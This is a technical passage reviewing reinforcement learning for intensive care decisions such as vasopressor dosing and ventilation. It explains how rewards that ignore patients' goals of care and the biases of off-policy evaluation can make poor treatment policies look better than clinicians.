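*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward that would explain observed decisions. Yu, Liu and Zhao (2019) applied it in *Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing* to decisions about when to take patients off a ventilator and how much propofol to give. They started with a seven-part reward, which included stable vital signs and time on the ventilator, and looked for the weights that best explained clinicians' decisions.

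For each set of weights, the program finds the best policy and its Q-values. It then calculates how probable the recorded actions would be if clinicians chose action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(αQ(s, a)). A larger α means they choose the best action more reliably. The program repeats this with slightly different weights, favouring those that make the recorded actions more probable.

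This assumes that all the clinicians had the same goal. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, clinicians gave a vasopressor to 90% of those under full treatment and 5% of those on comfort care. If α is 1, the Q-value of giving the drug minus that of withholding it equals the log odds of giving it. The difference is 2.20 under full treatment, a strong preference for the drug, and −2.94 under comfort care, a strong preference against it. Without data on each patient's goal, the program can use only the overall rate of 56%, and it infers a difference of 0.24, a weak preference for the drug that matches neither group.

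Yu and colleagues largely avoided this mixture by excluding patients who were not successfully discharged from hospital, but this means their inferred reward does not reflect how clinicians treat dying patients. Even with this exclusion, the data only weakly constrained the reward. The inferred weights ranged from 0.02 for avoiding a return to the ventilator to 0.28 for time spent on it, yet the resulting policy matched clinicians' actions only slightly more often than a policy with seven equal weights (53.9% versus 53.5% of the time).

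Bovenzi, Carmel and colleagues (2024), in *Pruning the Path to Optimal Care*, infer a reward, remove patients whose treatment departed far from the consensus, and infer the reward again. They intend this to remove poor decisions, but where comfort care is uncommon, it could also remove patients whose clinicians were following their wishes.

Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from the opposite assumption, that unusual decisions were nearly optimal and the records lack something the clinicians knew. They fit one reward to all patients, then keep it fixed and find the smallest adjustment for each patient that makes the recorded decisions look nearly optimal. Large adjustments suggest that important information is missing.

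A hospital could use this method to find charts worth checking for an unrecorded change of goals. It could not confirm that the goals had changed, because a clinician's error or a local custom would also require an adjustment to the reward. In the version that Benac and colleagues implement, the adjusted reward for a given patient depends only on the measurements, so it can't represent a family's decision made before any change in vital signs. They cite other methods that infer several rewards or allow goals to shift over time. Those methods might separate full treatment from comfort care, but someone would still have to check what each inferred reward represents.

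### Preferences taken from discharge summaries

Another approach learns a reward by comparing whole hospital stays. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, released in April 2026, used data on 25,370 MIMIC-IV stays. A language model read each discharge summary and scored the stay from 1 to 5. The researchers paired stays with different scores and trained a reward function to give the better one a higher total. In the standard model for such comparisons, the probability that stay i is better than stay j is

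P(i better than j) = exp(R_i) / [exp(R_i) + exp(R_j)]

where R_i and R_j are the total rewards for the two stays. The training method also demands a wider gap between the totals when the scores are further apart, and gives more weight to summaries that say more about sepsis treatment.

The preferences come from the researchers who wrote the scoring instructions. Every death scores 1 or 2, with 1 for a sudden death that treatment might have prevented and 2 for a prolonged or expected one. Survivors who move to hospice or comfort care, or who have a do-not-resuscitate order and a plan not to escalate treatment, should usually score 3, for survival with a poor outcome. A patient who died peacefully after the family agreed to stop life support can therefore score no higher than one who died after weeks of unwanted treatment.

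Three clinicians scored 150 of the summaries using the same scale. Their agreement with the model was almost as high as their agreement with each other (0.910 and 0.917, where 1 is perfect). This shows that the model applied the scale much as clinicians would, but no patient or family had a say in it.

The reward shifted the emphasis from survival towards recovery. Its correlation with death was −0.57, compared with −0.64 for a reward based only on mortality. Its correlation with days alive without organ support in the first week was 0.48, compared with 0.38. Patients had 0.84 fewer such days when clinicians' doses were one standard deviation further from the new policy, compared with 0.62 fewer for the same deviation from the survival policy. The corresponding associations with hospital death were nearly the same for both policies. These associations don't establish that following the new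 policy would help patients recover.

For patients with SOFA scores above 15, the learned reward was higher for moderate doses of fluid and vasopressor than for minimal treatment. That ranking could be right for a patient who hopes to recover but wrong for one on comfort care with the same organ failure. New scoring instructions could include whether treatment matched the patient's wishes, but the reward function would also need the patient's goal as an input, since it currently receives only the patient's measurements and the doses.

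### Function and quality of life

A few rewards distinguish between kinds of survival. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?* (2020) tested a reward that combines survival time with organ function at the end of the stay. For patients who live more than a year, organ function can greatly affect the reward, depending on the weight the designer gives it. But the reward also counts the hours a patient survives, so prolonging dying directly increases it.

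Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues (2024) studied ventilator settings in 1,118 Dutch intensive care admissions for COVID-19 in *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine*. Their final reward included death, discharge destination and length of stay in intensive care, which they used as a substitute for quality of life because they had no data from after discharge. For dying patients, length of stay is a poor measure of quality of life, since a stay can be short either because treatment spared them a long illness or because they died quickly.

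Roggeveen and colleagues also varied the balance between the final reward and rewards for better gas exchange in the lungs. Of 17,182 policies that had performed well, 44% did poorly when they were judged with a different balance. The researchers suggest that doctors and patients could choose a reward together, for example by deciding whether survival or quality of life matters more. They also hope to find policies that perform well across a range of patient preferences, which may be possible when preferences differ slightly, but not when patients disagree about whether to continue life support.

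*Benchmarking Offline Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning in Critical Care* (Bansal and Sharma, 2025) tested policies that let a clinician choose at the bedside how much to favor survival over a short stay. The clinician enters two weights, such as 0.7 for survival and 0.3 for a short stay, and the program adjusts its recommendations without retraining. A short stay mainly saves hospital resources, but a hospital could use the same technique for patients' priorities. Rewarding short stays may also reward early deaths unless the designer handles deaths separately.

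The results do not yet show that adjustable policies work better. With all the weight on survival, Bansal and Sharma's preferred method had an estimated value of 0.913 in one type of evaluation, but the confidence interval was 0.621 wide. In another type of evaluation, it scored 0.529, lower than the 0.574 for a conventional program trained with fixed weights.

### What a reward for the patient's own goal would need

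None of these rewards uses a goal that the patient or family has stated. To include one, a hospital would need a procedure for recording it. Patients should state the goal when they can. For the many who cannot, the family and doctors would have to agree on a goal, and a clinician would enter it as an order. The program should not guess the goal from vital signs, which can be the same for patients with different goals.

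For a patient who wants life support only while there is a reasonable chance of going home, the designer could give survival at home a value of +1 and survival in permanent dependency a value at or below that of death. Asking about the lowest acceptable chance of survival, as Donaldson and colleagues did, could help set the penalty for burden. The family would need to see what these numbers imply for treatment, since few people think about their wishes as numbers.

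Giving a move to comfort care a value of zero creates another problem. In the earlier comparison, treatment B saved slightly more patients than treatment A, but a program with this reward ranked A higher because fewer of A's patients died under full treatment. Such a program learns to avoid the penalty for death by favoring treatments after which families give up hope before the patient dies.

One remedy is to judge each decision by the patient's goal when it was made. All the patients wanted full treatment when the program chose between A and B, so a later death on comfort care counts as much as any other death. If everyone who moves to comfort care dies, the program then chooses B. Once a patient moves to comfort care, the reward for new decisions depends only on the distress they cause or relieve. This does not remove every bad incentive. A drug that keeps blood pressure near normal could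 delay a family's decision to stop treatment, and the delay would raise the program's expected reward if continued treatment offered any chance of survival.

The patient's goal will sometimes be missing or out of date. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a patient with no recorded goal would want comfort care. With the values from the earlier example of two patients in the same state, a program that maximises the average reward would stop life support, although the patient probably wants it to continue. Stopping has an expected loss of 0.8 × 0.06, or 0.048, compared with knowing the goal.

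Asking the family is far better. For a patient on comfort care, the extra distress of continuing treatment counts as a loss of 0.4. If that distress builds up evenly over 72 hours, two more hours of treatment while a doctor speaks to the family have an expected loss of about 0.002. The program should therefore leave current orders in place and alert the staff when it has no reliable goal. In an emergency there may be no time to ask, and the usual default is full treatment, because a doctor can stop life support later but can't undo a death.

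## Why the usual evaluations can miss the problem

Researchers can't try a new policy on patients, so they use off-policy evaluation, which estimates from old records how well the policy would have done. A policy that would keep vasopressors running against a family's wishes can score well, partly because the score usually depends on survival and partly because the records of patients whose treatment stopped distort the estimate.

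### How importance sampling works

The AI Clinician's designers used *weighted importance sampling*, which gives more weight to patients whose doctors happened to do what the new policy would have done. For one decision, the weight is

w = π₁(a | s) / π₀(a | s)

where a is the treatment the patient received in state s, π₁ is the new policy's probability of choosing it, and π₀ is the clinicians' probability.

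In a hypothetical group of 100 similar patients, clinicians gave a vasopressor to 80, of whom 60 survived. Of the 20 who did not receive it, 10 survived. A new policy would give the drug 40% of the time, so each treated patient has a weight of 0.4/0.8, or 0.5, and each untreated patient a weight of 0.6/0.2, or 3. Estimated survival under the new policy is (60 × 0.5 + 10 × 3) / (80 × 0.5 + 20 × 3), or 60%, compared with 70% under the clinicians.

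The weights multiply over a series of decisions. After 18 four-hour steps, a patient who received the drug every time has a weight of 0.5¹⁸, about four millionths, and one who never received it has a weight of 3¹⁸, about 387 million. A few records can therefore determine the result. The *effective sample size*, (Σw)² / Σw², estimates how many equally weighted patients would give as much information.

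The problem is worse for a policy that recommends a single dose, because any disagreement with the clinician would reduce a record's weight to zero. The AI Clinician's designers softened their policy for the evaluation, so that it chose the recommended dose 99% of the time and another dose 1% of the time. If that 1% is split evenly among the 24 other doses, and clinicians chose both doses being compared equally often, one disagreement still makes a record's weight 2,376 times smaller than agreement would.

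### A policy of never treating the sickest patients

Nanayakkara and colleagues pointed out that an agent that never treated critical patients could score very highly. Clinicians nearly always treat such patients, so the records of those who died under treatment would have weights close to zero, and most of the penalties would disappear from the estimate. They named one exception, patients whose families had decided to stop extraordinary measures.

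Those patients can change the estimate considerably. Suppose there are 1,000 patients and one decision for each. Of these, 800 are stable and need no vasopressor, and 760 of them survive. The other 200 are critical and have the same recorded state. Clinicians give the drug to the 160 under full treatment, and 80 survive, although only 32 would have survived without it. Clinicians have stopped vasopressors for the remaining 40, who are on comfort care, and all 40 die, as they would have with the drug.

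| Policy for critical patients | Estimated survival, all patients | True survival, all patients | Estimated survival, comfort care removed | True survival, comfort care removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What clinicians did | 84.0% | 84.0% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Always give the drug | 86.0% | 84.0% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Never give the drug | 76.0% | 79.2% | 95.0% | 82.5% |

Removing the comfort care patients leaves no critical patient in the data who went without the drug. The estimate for never giving it is then based entirely on the stable patients, so the worst of the three policies gets the highest score. Nanayakkara and colleagues described this failure.

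Keeping the comfort care patients prevents this, but only because their deaths make never giving the drug look worse than it is. Clinicians appear to withhold the drug from 20% of critical patients, so each of the 40 comfort care patients has a weight of 5, and together they represent all 200 critical patients.

The same 40 patients make treating everyone look better than what the clinicians did. Their deaths lower the clinicians' score but have no weight in the estimate for a policy that would have continued the drug. That policy seems to save 20 more people in every 1,000, although it saves no additional patients. This error is especially relevant to agents that recommend more vasopressors near death, as those in the 2022 study did.

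The error also depends on how long patients live after treatment stops. If all 200 critical patients lived through a second identical decision, each comfort care patient would have a weight of 25, and estimated survival under never giving the drug would fall to 42%. The false advantage of always giving it would shrink to 0.3 percentage points, because the weights would also overstate the share of critical patients. If they lived through a third such decision, the advantage would become a disadvantage of 1.6 points.

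Nanayakkara and colleagues put their own off-policy estimates in a supplement and did not claim that their policy would improve outcomes.

### The AI Clinician's results

The AI Clinician's designers tested it on 79,073 admissions to other American intensive care units. They estimated the value of its policy at 84.5 and that of the clinicians' policy at 56.9, on a scale from −100 to +100. The AI Clinician would have given vasopressors 30% of the time, compared with 17% for the clinicians.

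A value of 84.5 is implausibly high. The evaluation discounts the final reward by 0.99 for each step after the first, so a survivor with a 14-step record, about the average length in MIMIC-III, scores 87.8. At that length, an average of 84.5 means that about 98% of the weighted patients survived. The clinicians' 56.9 corresponds to about 82%, close to the 83.6% who actually survived their hospital stay. Shorter records would lower the 98% somewhat, but a dosing rule is unlikely to prevent most deaths from sepsis. A few survivors probably received most of the weight.

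The designers had also built 500 models and chosen the one whose policy had the highest lower confidence limit on this same measure. When they repeated the evaluation with 500 different estimates of the clinicians' policy, the AI Clinician's lower limit exceeded the clinicians' upper limit 66.4% of the time.

A separate analysis compared the doses patients received with those the AI Clinician recommended, averaged over each patient's record. Mortality was lowest when the doses matched and rose as the gap widened in either direction. When the vasopressor doses differed, clinicians had given the lower dose 75% of the time.

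Withdrawing treatment could produce part of that curve. Suppose 900 patients are under full treatment and 10% of them die whatever their dose. Half receive the recommended dose on average and half receive less. Another 60 patients die after staff stop a vasopressor that the program would have continued. Mortality is then 10% among patients whose doses matched and 20.6% among those who received less. Patients taken off high doses have the largest gaps between recommended and actual dose, so mortality could also rise with the size of the gap. Patients who received more than the recommended dose could have higher mortality for a different reason, which is that clinicians give the most vasopressor to the sickest patients, who die more often. Mortality could therefore be lowest at the recommended dose even if the dose made no difference.

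The designers excluded patients with suspected withdrawal, which offers some protection. If this removed 45 of the 60 patients in the example, mortality among those who received less would fall to 12.9%. But patients who died with the infusion still running after an agreement not to raise the dose remain in the data. If the program recommended a higher dose, their deaths would appear to result from too little vasopressor.

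### The dispute over the evaluation

In *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) noticed that a policy of giving no drugs at all scored higher than the clinicians in most of the 500 models. They argued that importance sampling almost ignores patients for whom the program's recommendation differed from the clinicians' treatment, so the program "does not get graded on the tough cases". A patient who dies despite good care lowers the clinicians' score, but a program can avoid the penalty by recommending a different treatment.

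They also tried to reproduce the work with 5,366 MIMIC-III patients who had all received both fluids and vasopressors, using one-hour steps. Their best policy had an estimated value of 40, equivalent to 30% mortality in a group where 40% had died. But a plot of its recommendations for one patient showed no treatment during hours of dangerously low blood pressure.

Komorowski and colleagues replied that a different model trained on a small, selected group could not show whether their results were reproducible. They agreed that the estimate for the no-drug policy excludes everyone who received a drug and so covers only the healthiest patients. But they denied that this bias explained their own program's score. They argued that a program that benefited from it would mostly recommend no treatment, whereas theirs recommended more vasopressor than clinicians gave.

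That defence is weak. The program learned its doses from estimated transitions between states. The designers used importance sampling only afterwards, to choose among finished models and test the chosen one, so a policy can benefit from the bias without having learned to exploit it. For the same reason, Jeter and colleagues were wrong to suggest that importance sampling had taught the program to avoid treating the sickest patients. As the table above shows, a policy that treats more patients than clinicians did can also score too high.

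Komorowski and colleagues also checked their model of how patients move between states by simulating 2.5 million patient histories under the clinicians' policy. In the simulation, 22.47% of patients died, compared with 22.5% in the data. This check could not have revealed the problem, because a model can correctly predict the results of the clinicians' own policy even when hidden goals distort its estimates for any other policy.

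They did acknowledge a limitation of the agreement curve. Because it averages the gaps over a patient's stay, someone who received a litre too much fluid and later a litre too little counts as having received the recommended treatment. Similarly, a patient who received more vasopressor than the program recommended for a day and then had the drug withdrawn could appear to have followed the policy.

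### Newer evaluations

*Position* (2024), a critique of reinforcement learning for treatment decisions, complains that the field has no standard measure of success. Researchers often report several estimates for this reason. *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026), for example, uses four:

- *Model-based evaluation* learns how patients move between states and simulates the new policy.
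- *Fitted Q evaluation* learns the Q-values that treatments would have if the new policy made all later decisions.
- Weighted importance sampling reweights the recorded histories.
- *Weighted doubly robust evaluation* combines importance sampling with fitted Q-values to make the estimate less variable.

These methods have different weaknesses, but none can recover a goal of care that is missing from the data. In the example of 1,000 patients, all four would estimate 86.0% survival for always giving the drug, because all would infer from the 160 treated patients that half of critical patients survive with it. Their agreement would not show that the estimate is right.

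*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), a large study of clot-preventing drugs after stroke, shows how convincing a false result can look. The effective sample size for importance sampling was 0.21%, so 1,000 patients gave about as much information as two. The researchers relied instead on fitted Q evaluation, which indicated a small but statistically significant improvement over the clinicians (p = 0.048). Adding an intermediate reward strengthened the result (p = 0.0002) and gave an E-value of 18.37, which would normally suggest that only a very strong hidden factor could explain it away. The researchers nevertheless attributed the improvement to confounding. When they compared five families of algorithms using a common reward, they found no positive evidence of improvement.

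OVISS, the study of vasopressin timing by Kalimouttou and colleagues, also used weighted importance sampling. The learned rule scored 31 points higher than the clinicians, with a confidence interval from 15 to 52. According to The Bottom Line's critical appraisal, *OVISS*, the reward subtracts 20 points for death and adds one for each hour the patient survives, along with points for improvements such as lower lactate. If we ignore the discount, a patient who dies after 44 hours can therefore score the same as one who leaves for a ward after 24, because keeping a dying patient alive for 20 more hours cancels the penalty for death.

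Because OVISS did not account for code status, its data could include patients who had declined further escalation. The rule recommended vasopressin for most patients, so the treatment these patients received would mostly differ from its recommendations. Their records would therefore get little weight in evaluating the rule, but their deaths would still count against the clinicians.

Of the 2,362 patients for whom the rule recommended vasopressin and clinicians started it, only 14% received it in the hour the rule chose. The association between following the rule and lower mortality was no longer statistically significant when Kalimouttou and colleagues used two-hour steps or gave the parts of the reward equal weight. The critical care physician Natalie Achamallah cautions in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality* that OVISS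 does not show that such programs make these decisions better than clinicians. Kalimouttou and colleagues call for randomised trials before anyone uses the rule at the bedside.

Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, did more to account for treatment limitations by excluding MIMIC-IV data from periods when a comfort-measures-only order was in place. This removes the clearest cases, but not agreements not to raise a dose or decisions not yet entered as orders.

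An average over all patients can hide differences between groups. One program finds the 100 patient records most similar to the current patient's and recommends the treatment with the lowest hospital mortality among them. In 6,928 patients held back from training, its estimated value was 2.97 points higher than that of the clinicians' decisions, on a scale where survival earns 15 points and death loses 15. But among patients with abnormal results in several organ systems, its estimated value was 2.98 points lower. That estimate was too imprecise to show that the program did worse than the clinicians in this group, but its performance relative to theirs was significantly worse than in other patients.

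### What physicians do with the advice

*Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), a study of how clinicians respond to treatment recommendations, notes that these affect patients only if clinicians act on them. Sivaraman and colleagues tested this in late 2025 in a randomised experiment with 228 American critical care physicians, who each chose treatments for four to six complex cases based on real MIMIC-IV patients. The physicians received one of three kinds of advice: a single recommended treatment, a few options to consider, or a few options to avoid. They received no advice for one randomly selected case.

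Five sepsis experts had rated every possible treatment for each case without seeing the program's output. Physicians chose a top-rated treatment 47.1% of the time without advice, 56.3% with a single recommendation, 47.9% with options to consider and 42.9% with options to avoid. None of the three kinds of advice differed significantly from no advice, although a single recommendation was significantly better than options to avoid.

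A single recommendation still raised the share of physicians who chose exactly that treatment from 8.0% to 26.8%, and the rise did not differ significantly between good and poor advice. Always following the recommendation would have produced a top-rated choice only 31.8% of the time. Physicians did better than that partly because they adapted poor advice, for example by accepting the fluid plan but changing the vasopressor plan.

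None of the cases involved comfort care. In one, a man with metastatic pancreatic cancer had declined CPR and intubation but otherwise wanted aggressive treatment so that he could go home to his family. The case description given to physicians included these wishes, and vasopressors were compatible with them.

A recommendation to continue vasopressors at the end of life would probably influence some physicians too, but the experiment did not test this. Adapting the advice might not help in that case. A lower dose can be a sensible compromise between two plans for a patient under full treatment, but if a family has agreed to stop life support, a lower dose still continues it.

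A doctor who attended the family meeting could easily dismiss the recommendation. There is a greater risk that a doctor covering the unit at night, who has not read the notes, would follow it. In the experiment, the program presented its recommended treatment as the one with the lowest risk of death. That could be true for a dying patient without being a reason to continue treatment. The recommendation could also affect patients whose goals have not yet changed, if it leads a doctor to put off talking with the family. Only three of the 158 physicians who wrote comments asked for the program to consider goals besides survival.

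### Checks that would expose the problem

Overall averages can hide errors near death because the hours just before death are a small part of the data. In the cohort that Nanayakkara and colleagues studied, the last ten hours before each of the 1,828 deaths together make up about 0.7% of the hourly records. A policy's choices could differ from the clinicians' decisions in all of those hours and still match them more than 99% of the time.

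The most direct check is to split the results by code status at the time of each decision. For patients under full treatment, researchers should re-estimate the clinicians' policy from that group alone before calculating weights. In the example of 1,000 patients, a policy of always giving the drug would then lose its false advantage and score the same as the clinicians. A policy of never giving it should get no score, because every critical patient under full treatment received the drug. For patients on comfort care, a survival score is of little use, and researchers should report how often the policy recommends treatment that the patient or family has declined.

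Researchers can also compare the weighted group of patients with the original one. A new policy cannot change how old or sick patients were on arrival, so the averages of those characteristics should be about the same in both groups. In the example without comfort care patients, critical patients are 17% of the original group but have no weight in the estimate for never giving the drug. The comparison should also include code status, because comparing severity alone can miss the problem. When comfort care patients are included, the weighted group has the right share of critical patients, but all of them are on comfort care, compared with one in five in the original group.

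Evaluations can also be tested on obviously bad policies. If giving no drugs to anyone scores higher than the clinicians, as it did in most of the AI Clinician's models, the evaluation cannot be trusted to rank more plausible policies. Tests like Ren and Liao's, which raised patients' lactate, can show whether a policy has copied the withdrawal of life support, which an average prediction error can miss.

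Finally, clinicians should review a sample of late disagreements, selected according to the patient's risk at the time. They should see only notes written before the decision, without knowing the outcome or which choice was the program's. They could then record whether anyone had agreed to limit treatment, whether the patient's blood pressure still responded to the drug, and whether the chart was complete. If 60 of 100 disagreements involved an agreed limit, the true share would probably be between 50% and 70%. Researchers could then check the remaining cases for treatment that clinicians should have given.
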